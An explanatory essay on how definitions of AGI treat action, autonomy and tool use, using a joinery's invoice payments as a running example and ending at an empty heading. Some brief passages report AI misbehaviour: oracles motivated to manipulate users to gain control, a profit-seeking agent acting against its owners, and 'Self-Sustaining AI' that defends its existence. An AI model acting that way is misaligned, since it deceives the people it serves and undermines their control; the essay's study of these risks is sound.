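# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the role of action-taking and tool use

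## What it means for an AI system to advise, to act and to use tools

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s the term belonged to a small group of researchers whom many of their colleagues considered cranks. AGI is now a stated goal of several AI companies, but the companies and researchers still have no common definition. Definitions differ on whether the system must be able to act or only give good answers, and on whether the search engines, programs and payment services it uses count as part of it.

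Both disagreements came up in a public dispute in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the processors Nvidia sells. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions",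 as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. On 10 September the AGI Society, which promotes research on the subject, made a similar criticism of both men in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and added that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

The complaint is fair, but other remarks by the two men suggest that both were judging AI by what it can do. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman linked the start of an "AGI era" to computer use, meaning a model that operates a computer as a person would. Huang had already said in March that AGI was here. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026).

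Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI differently. He told Musser that it came with the first large language models, because the set of things a person could ask of them was open-ended. If he is right, AGI arrived years before Astra became skilled with a mouse, so that skill is not a requirement. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI early on, would not call today's systems AGI because, in his view, they need far too much data to learn what they know and far too much computing power to answer even a simple question. These objections have little to do with acting. Whether acting and tool use count is therefore only part of the disagreement, but it is the part that also bears on what a system may be trusted to do, and it is hard to discuss without knowing what goes on inside an agent.

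### One cycle of an agent

OpenAI designed Astra to work directly inside software, "rather than just recommending what a person should do next", as Axios puts it. It is meant to be an agent rather than an adviser. An adviser only produces information or recommendations, which a person may or may not follow. An agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions that change something outside itself.

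For example, a joinery might have £6,000 in its bank account and four supplier invoices in its inbox: two from a timber merchant for £3,200 each, one for hinges and screws at £450, and one for electricity at £610. The total is £7,460, more than the firm has, but the merchant has billed the same delivery twice under different invoice numbers. The firm should therefore pay three invoices, £4,260 in all, and query the duplicate. An AI adviser would give the owner a list of the three invoices to pay, whereas an AI agent would pay them itself.

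A language model cannot make a payment by itself. It takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. The harness, which is the software around the model, does the rest. It gives the model context, keeps its notes, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool is anything outside the model that the model can call on.

1. The owner sets a goal: pay what is due this week, pay nothing twice, and keep at least £1,000 in the account.
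2. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will have in front of it: the instruction, the date, notes from earlier weeks and a description of each available tool. Here there are three tools. One reads the inbox, one looks up orders in the ledger and one sends a payment.
3. The model produces an output. This can be prose for the owner, or a request in a fixed format with the name of a tool and the details that the tool needs. The first output is a request to read the inbox.
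4. The harness recognises the request as a tool call, checks that the owner has permitted that tool, and runs it.
5. The result, the text of the four invoices, comes back, and the harness adds it to the context.
6. The model takes its next step from the longer context. It produces a call to the ledger, and the result shows one order number behind both timber invoices. Three more passes produce three payment calls, for £3,200, £450 and £610.
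7. On the last pass the model produces a short report to the owner and no tool call, and the harness stops. It would also have stopped at a limit on steps or spending, had the owner set one, or if she had halted it herself.

That makes six passes through the model and five tool calls, two of which fetched information and three of which moved money. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, repeats an earlier description that fits this split, in which tools let an agent pull information from an outside source or push information to it. An adviser can pull any amount of information from the inbox and the ledger and remain an adviser, as long as the owner makes the payments. Using tools and acting are therefore separate, and a definition of AGI can require either one without the other.

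*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition of action, which includes fetching information from a website. By that definition, the joinery's adviser is already an agent once it opens the inbox. The narrower definition suits someone deciding on permissions, because an unnecessary look at the ledger wastes a few seconds, while a wrong payment costs £3,200. The line it draws is imperfect, since a search sent to an outside service can reveal confidential information.

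In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman describes the past two years as a "connector era". Someone had to write a special link between the model and each program, and the model could not use software without a suitable interface. With computer use, the model works from the screen and needs no such link. Its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and each result is a new picture of the screen. The cycle is otherwise the same, but the permissions differ. A connector that can only read the ledger cannot send money, whereas a model using the bank's website can, in principle, press any button the owner could, unless the bank or the harness blocks it.

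### The same model as adviser and as agent

Now suppose the owner removes only the payment tool. The first two passes go as before. On the third, the model cannot pay, so it produces a list with a note about the duplicate, and the cycle ends. The system has become an adviser, although its model is unchanged and spotted the duplicate equally well both times.

Whether Astra is an agent therefore depends on its harness and permissions. The harness can also change how well a model performs. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar game-like environments, rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness let the model keep its reasoning between moves.

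A third arrangement falls between these two. The owner restores the payment tool, but the harness holds each payment until she clicks to approve it. Whether this system is still an agent depends on the definition, and Lassiter and Bent show that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and a system that waits for a click three times in one morning is doubtfully independent. Anthropic, a rival developer, considers whether the model directs its own process and tool use. The system easily meets that standard, because the model still chose what to look up, in what order, and which invoices to put forward. It also meets the definition used here, since its calls lead to payments. The click restricts something else, which the word "agent" is too imprecise to describe.

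### Capability, agency and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do when it has permission and the means to do it. Feng and colleagues distinguish it from agency and autonomy, two properties that people often confuse. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action, and they treat a system with more tools as having more agency. Autonomy is how far the developers have designed the system to operate without its user's involvement. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended if the task is simple and well bounded.

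In one illustration, an agent that can call only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Another agent, which has many tools but stops to get the user's feedback, has more agency and less autonomy. A single model can have either combination, depending on how the software around it connects it to tools and users.

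| Set-up of the same model | Can it move money? | When the owner comes in | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when she asks about the invoices | No | At the start, and again to pay | Low | Low |
| Runs every night and leaves a list | No | To read the list and pay | Low | High |
| Has the payment tool but needs approval | Yes | Before each of the three payments | Higher | Low |
| Has the payment tool and reports afterwards | Yes | After the money has gone | Higher | High |

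Capability is the same in every row of the table, so a system that works alone is not necessarily advanced. A standing order at the bank pays the rent every month without anyone's involvement, and nobody considers it AGI. Nor is a supervised system necessarily weak. A firm that adds an approval step to Astra learns nothing from that about what Astra could do without one. This also creates a problem for any definition of AGI that requires autonomy in this sense, because the owner of the joinery could turn an AGI into something less by switching on an approval step.

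The three may be harder to separate than the table suggests. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton treat autonomy as one of seven dimensions of agency, along with representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and learning. They also argue that agency is more than an addition to intelligence, because acting is a main way of learning. An action tests an expectation, and the outcome can show that the expectation was wrong. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. On this view, a system that has never acted may be less capable as a result. But the argument is about how capability develops, and once a model exists, its owner can still choose how often it must stop and check with her.

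A driverless taxi is a hard case for Feng and colleagues' view that an AI system's autonomy is a design decision. The car sometimes has to brake in a split second, with no time to consult anyone, so it needs considerable autonomy to be usable, whatever its designers prefer. Designers have more freedom to choose when the task can wait for a person's answer. Much office work, such as processing an invoice, can usually wait. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer.

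### Two senses of "tool"

In the cycle above, a tool is something the model uses, such as the inbox reader, the ledger or the payment service. People also call the AI system itself a tool, meaning the role it plays for a person. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer suggests that OpenAI presents AI as a tool, in contrast to rivals who might seem to be "creating God". Brockman replies that his colleagues think hard about whether to describe the technology as a person or as a tool, and he connects the choice with keeping human judgement, oversight and control. That exchange is about who is in charge and doesn't address whether Astra needs a code interpreter for arithmetic.

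Both senses of "tool" can apply to one system. Feng and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a medical question to a second agent with specialist knowledge. The chatbot calls on that agent just as the joinery's model calls on the ledger, but the agent is also an AI system in its own right. Here, "tool" always has the first sense, something a model calls on. "Adviser" and "agent" are more exact terms for the role a system plays towards a person. Someone could accept both "Astra is only a tool" and "Astra did it with tools", because the two claims are about different things.

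### The order of the decisions

Anyone judging whether a system is AGI, and what it may do, faces six decisions, each easier once the previous one is made. The first is which definition to use, because without a shared one Brockman, Agüera y Arcas and Bach can all be right about Astra in their own terms. The second is whether a system that only advises can qualify, such as one that picks the right three invoices but cannot pay them. The third is whether the system is the model alone or the model with its harness, notes and ledger, since a test result applies only to what was included in the test. Once that is settled, the fourth is whether the system can complete a task, from the inbox to the payment, which has to be tested. The results inform the fifth decision, which is what tasks to delegate, with what authority and within what limits. The sixth is who is responsible for the results, which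 depends on what the owner delegated. If the duplicate goes through and £3,200 leaves the account, responsibility depends a good deal on whether the owner had clicked "approve".

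## Choosing a definition of AGI: which ones require action

If the joinery's adviser, which picks the right three invoices and leaves the owner to pay them, did equally well at every other kind of office work, it would count as AGI under some definitions but not others. Some definitions require a system to act, or at least to be able to. One mathematical definition measures success in environments, where an action can be as small as sending a message. The rest require only cognition, though several leave some room for action.

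### Definitions that require action

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "highly autonomous" and "work" mean that this definition requires action. For example, listing invoices helps with the job of paying suppliers, but the job isn't finished until the suppliers have been paid.

Business Standard splits this wording into two requirements, breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each action. It concludes that Astra moves further towards the autonomy requirement than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step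 workflow, it scored 41.4%. These results cannot show that Astra meets the charter's definition, because they compare it with another model or a perfect score rather than with people across most paid work.

It makes more sense to read "highly autonomous" as meaning that the system can work unsupervised, whether or not anyone lets it. Otherwise, an approval step at the joinery would be enough to disqualify an AGI.

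In *Position*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI. They say the charter offers a possible measure, economic value, but they see two problems with it. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. A system also has to be in use to produce value, so legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system from qualifying as AGI.

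OpenAI's wording has changed over time. In April 2024, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that a system that only gives advice could meet. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the company's public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That version drops autonomy and adds "cognitive", and both changes affect whether the definition requires action. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. By September 2026, Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Anyone who relies on "OpenAI's definition" should therefore give the wording and the date.

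Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term AGI, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He described systems that would match the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. This definition seems to require action, because "any phase" includes jobs such as flying an aircraft, where advice can't replace a pilot. "Usable" is still weaker than "autonomous", since a system that only advises a general is usable in planning a campaign. Morris and colleagues object to the definition's comparison with the brain. The neural networks behind today's language models perform well without learning as people do, so a close resemblance to the brain seems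 unnecessary.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, is the most explicit about action. Suleyman (2023) proposed a "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI receives $100,000 and has a few months to make $1 million on a retail web platform. He wants to know what the machine can do, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such", so even a good business plan would not pass on its own. He calls a system that could pass Artificial Capable Intelligence (ACI) and treats it as a milestone on the way to AGI. According to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026), he restated the test in January 2026 and added that the AI must make the money legally.

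The word "legally" excludes fraud, but a system could still succeed by luck, and the 2026 version does not mention a retail platform. Suppose a developer runs 20 copies of a system, and each copy stakes its whole $100,000 on a fair, legal bet that pays $1 million one time in ten. On average, two copies will win, and the chance of at least one winning is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The developer can then publicise a winner without mentioning the other copies. A success reported without the number of attempts is therefore a warning sign. Testers can guard against this by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing every result.

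Morris and colleagues worry instead that, under this test, a system aiming only at profit may pursue it in ways its owners would not want. They still praise Suleyman for choosing a complex, multi-step task that people value. Such tasks are the main attraction of definitions that require action, because an employer or a regulator mostly wants to know what a system will bring about. Some failures also appear only when a system acts. For example, a system that lists invoices perfectly might still type the wrong account number.

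These definitions go wrong when they confuse what a system can do with what other people let it do. A system that could run a shop fails Suleyman's test if no bank will give it an account. In such cases, the record shows a refusal by someone else rather than a mistake by the system.

### Intelligence as success in environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took a more abstract approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their "agent" is anything that receives observations and produces outputs, which is broader than the sense used here. The formula is:

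Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from everything it has observed so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. It receives each action and returns an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
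- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum of the weighted rewards, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

In the formula, an action is a symbol from a fixed list, and it can stand for anything, including a sentence or a payment. An adviser is therefore a policy whose actions are messages. At the joinery, the observation is the text of the four invoices and the action is the message "pay these three". The owner, who is part of the environment, reads the message and makes the payments, and the reward follows.

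Three toy environments show how this affects the score, though a program for a real environment would be far longer than a few bits. In the first, the system is rewarded for answering a question correctly. In the second, it is rewarded when its owner has paid the right invoices on its advice. In the third, a banking program accepts only payment commands and ignores prose.

| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Reward for the adviser | Reward for a system that also sends commands |
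|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Owner who follows advice | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Banking program | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.375** | **0.4375** |

The adviser's score is about 86% of the other system's. Never sending a command lowers its score but doesn't disqualify it, because the measure has no pass mark.

Suppose the owner follows the advice only four times in five. The adviser's reward in that environment drops to 0.8 and its total to 0.35, although its advice is as good as before. The score therefore depends on both the quality of the advice and its influence on the reader, so a more persuasive adviser would score higher than an equally accurate but less persuasive one. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose. Someone who fears that an AI could manipulate people has good reason to count its messages as actions.

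The measure is attractive because it needs no list of human jobs or human comparison group, and it applies to any system on the same scale. It also requires the judge to state which environment a claim of success refers to. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the program's length. The measure can rank systems, but it has no threshold for deciding whether any of them is AGI.

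ARC-AGI-3, a practical test in the same spirit, uses unfamiliar game-like environments and shows how success in environments can mislead. In the run in which Astra scored 99.9%, it also needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels, according to Business Standard. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says this is not proof of AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. In Legg and Hutter's terms, Astra earned nearly all the reward available in a small part of E.

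### Definitions that count cognition alone

Legg also helped popularise the most familiar definition. In 2001, unaware of Gubrud's paper, he suggested "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a name for a book. Morris and colleagues summarise the idea that both men popularised as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Whether this definition requires action depends on the word "cognitive". The definition doesn't specify which tasks count or which people set the standard.

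The book itself, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, has a longer definition that includes "autonomous self-control". The phrase may mean control over one's own thinking rather than freedom from supervision. Even so, a founding text for this group of definitions included autonomy, and later authors left it out.

Morris and colleagues, with Legg among them, left it out deliberately. From their nine cases they drew six principles for a definition of AGI:

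1. Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it. Consciousness and human-like understanding are not requirements.
2. Measure both generality, meaning the range of tasks, and performance, meaning how well the system does them.
3. Require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but no physical tasks.
4. Look at potential rather than deployment. It is enough to demonstrate that a system could do the work.
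5. Test with realistic tasks that people value, even where these are harder to score than standard benchmarks.
6. Describe a path with levels instead of a single finishing line.

Morris and colleagues require performance as well as generality, whereas Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig considered generality enough. They reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general enough. Their levels are based on how well a system performs most cognitive tasks, compared with adults who have the relevant skill.

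| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Earlier definitions that fit it best |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg; Shanahan; Suleyman |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile | |
| Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
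| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human | |

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, defined AGI as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, and no public system as Competent. Suppose 100 trained bookkeepers process the joinery's invoices and the model does better than 60 of them, which puts it at the 60th percentile. The model is Competent at that task, but to be a Competent AGI it would have to reach the 50th percentile on most other cognitive tasks too.

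Morris and colleagues conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy" and give autonomy a separate scale. A developer could build an AGI and choose never to let it work alone. But this does not prove that a system that only gives advice would qualify, because by "cognitive" they mean only non-physical. Paying an invoice through a bank's website is a non-physical task, and a realistic one that people value. Morris and colleagues leave it to others to write the list of tasks and decide whether this one belongs on it. They also don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they guess that it will be very high and probably short of 100%.

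#### A test battery with almost no action in it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It lists ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% signifies AGI.

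| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

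These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone may apply the battery to a newer model, since its designers intended people to grade systems by hand and publish their own estimates. But a score from 2025 cannot support Brockman's claim about Astra.

The battery hardly tests action. Planning is worth 1%, and the sample question asks for a 14-day itinerary through three European cities, with direct flights between only some of them. The system writes a plan but doesn't book any flights. Pointer fluency, also worth 1%, is the closest thing to acting on a computer, and the sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5 earned the point for planning and nothing for the pointer. Taken literally, the scoring means that an adviser that was perfect at everything else but could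 not move a pointer would score 99% and fall short of AGI, though moving a pointer has little to do with whether it could run a business.

Giving action more weight would not change the total much. If action became an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others, GPT-5 would score about 52% with no marks for it and 61% with full marks. An average can hide a complete failure in one area. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

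"A Definition of AGI" covers action in separate definitions of several other kinds of AI, any of which could arrive before or after AGI. Self-Sustaining AI can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Recursive AI can do all of AI research and development without human input, producing much better AI systems. Replacement AI does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. With these terms, one can call a system AGI without implying that it can support itself, and worry about a self-sustaining system that is far from AGI.

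Gary Marcus, who complained that Huang had offered no definitions, co-wrote the paper. In 2022 he proposed his own definition with five test tasks, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. That task requires a body, but the 2025 battery leaves out physical skills, so even one person's definitions can differ on what AGI must do.

#### DeepMind's taxonomy puts action inside cognition

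Burnell and colleagues propose ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Generation, the ability to produce outputs, includes three kinds of action (motor control, computer control and tool use) as well as text, speech and thoughts.

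They separate choosing an action from carrying it out. If the joinery's model decides to pay the timber merchant and then clicks the wrong button, the fault is in generation. If it clicks accurately but pays the duplicate invoice, the fault is more likely in reasoning or attention. These faults need different fixes, and a single pass or fail on "pay the invoices" would not distinguish them.

To score each faculty, testers would give the system private tasks it had never seen, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A score below the human median in any faculty indicates a significant weakness. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would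 still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

The taxonomy thus differs somewhat from the 2023 DeepMind paper, although Morris and Legg worked on both. A system that only gives advice could write and speak perfectly and still lack computer control, which Burnell and colleagues list under generation. They also list motor control, whereas the earlier paper made physical skills optional. It is unclear how much lacking either ability would lower a system's score, because Burnell and colleagues have not settled how to combine the tasks within a faculty. They also find that existing tests leave large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

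Cognitive definitions have the advantage of separating ability from permission. Testers can examine a system safely in a laboratory, find its weak points, and get the same result whether or not a bank would give it an account. But a system with a good cognitive profile may not perform well at real work. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real tasks. If a system scores well but its users keep having to finish its jobs, the definition has probably missed something they need.

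### Matching the definition to its use

The best definition of AGI depends on its purpose. A contract needs an event that both sides can verify, a forecast needs a question that someone can settle later, and a safety policy needs a warning that comes before the harm.

#### A contract

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces Microsoft and OpenAI's attempt to write AGI into a contract, starting in 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Those rights could be worth billions of dollars, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle whether AGI had arrived.

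A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced the vague wording with a number. According to investor documents that The Information described, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can be enormously profitable. A program that only chose advertisements would pass after five years if it made a profit of $20 billion a year. A system that could do any office job might never pass if its owner sold it at cost. In both cases, a change in the price or the market would change the verdict even if the system stayed the same, which is a reason to doubt this test.

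The companies also had to agree on who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Fortune reports that OpenAI alone had that authority until October 2025, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Under revised terms, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs a definition of AGI to apply.

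The clause now appears to be gone. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue share payments would continue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about progress that the clause is dead, and The Decoder states that it is gone. Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, a comment Siegler also quotes, and this supports them. Both companies had strong reasons to find a workable definition of AGI, but they ended up with calendar dates and a cap on payments. Others drafting a contract could avoid the difficulty of defining AGI by using dates and a cap from the start.

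#### A forecast

Forecasters need questions that can be settled without dispute, so Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses lists of tasks. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The list for its question on the first "general" AI system includes a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, high scores on questions from many subjects and on programming problems, and the assembly of a model car by a robot. Only the second question requires physical work, a difference that readers can't see when a headline reports either date as "when AGI arrives".

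In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of forecasts, relied on a person's judgment instead of a list by asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. That question is easy to settle, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology. Lists, on the other hand, become outdated. A system could transform office work while the question remained unresolved because no one had tried to make the system build a model car.

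#### A safety policy

A safety policy does not need to use the term AGI. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which Morris and colleagues describe, defined risk levels by the dangerous capabilities a system might have and set containment and deployment measures for each level. According to Business Standard, OpenAI similarly restricted Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities to a small group of vetted users because the model had crossed the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. A model crosses that threshold when it can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI.

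A policy that applies only once AGI exists could come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues would not score a system without long-term memory as AGI, but such a system might still break into a hospital's network in a single session. For this reason, they define Cyberwarfare AI and Pandemic AI separately, as types that could arrive before AGI. Burnell and colleagues add that a list of abilities omits a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, which should also inform decisions about deployment.

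Anyone who has to decide both whether a system is AGI and what it may do will probably find it most practical to use a cognitive definition for the first decision and separate tests of action for the second. The two answers can then differ without contradiction. However, "AGI" will sound less momentous than it does in OpenAI's charter, and people who have the charter in mind may misunderstand the term.

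### The definitions compared

"Deployment" in the table means that the system must be in real use, beyond a demonstration.

| Definition | Is action required? | Is deployment required? | Is physical work required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, "highly autonomous" | Implied, according to Morris and colleagues | Unclear, since "work" has no stated limit |
| Gubrud | Yes, in some phases of operations | No, "usable" is enough | Unclear |
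| Suleyman's ACI | Yes | Yes, with real money | No |
| Reported $100 billion profit test | No | Unclear, since the wording was "ability to generate" | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Only in a sense that includes messages | No | No |
| Legg and Goertzel | Not stated | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Depends on the list of tasks | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Barely, 1% for moving a pointer | No | No |
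| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, as part of one faculty | No | Motor control is on the list, with no fixed weight |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Yes, in a video game | No | No |
| Metaculus, first "general" AI | Yes | No | Yes, assembling a model car |

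## Deciding whether a system that only advises can count as AGI

Most of the definitions that count only cognition allow for an AGI that never acts. People debated whether such a system could match an agent's intelligence before today's language models existed. Most of them were concerned with safety and wanted to know whether an AI that only makes suggestions would be easier to control. Their arguments are still useful because both sides had to explain what acting adds to intelligence.

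### Proposals for an AI that only answers

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known proposal for a system that only advises in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI. He criticized the institute for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. He suggested instead a "tool AI" modelled on Google Maps, which compares possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

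In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given a set of data, D. At the joinery, D would be the invoices, the ledger and the balance of £6,000, and P might be the value of genuine debts paid without taking the account below £1,000. A would be to pay the three invoices, £4,260 in all. The tool then summarises its calculation for the user, with the likely effects of A and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries out A. If the calculation is a separate step in the code, the programmer can make the system do either. Karnofsky's "tool" is therefore an adviser in the terms used here, not something that a model calls on.

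He expected AGI to take this form by default because practically all software could already run that way. He was less confident that intelligence can always be cleanly separated into scoring the options and then acting on one.

In *Thinking inside the box*, the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define a similar design, the oracle, as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different, because writers on oracles usually pictured an agent locked in a box, with a goal it could pursue only through its answers. A wrong answer from Karnofsky's tool is a mistake, like a bad route, but a wrong answer from an oracle could also serve the oracle's goal. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating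 their users.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general intelligence has to belong to a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of AI systems that each perform some task. If AI can automate the task of developing new AI systems, the collection can produce a service for whatever people need, although no single member is general. In his January 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence". The services include agents, which he calls "a class of service-providing products", as quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Pablo (2022). An agent could act by paying invoices, for example, so Drexler's work does not show that advice is enough. It supports the narrower claim that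 generality does not require one system with goals of its own.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, estimating how likely each answer is to be true. One intended use is to check agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The estimate would then have an effect without a person reading it, which makes it harder to describe the Scientist AI as a system that only advises.

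### The reply to Karnofsky

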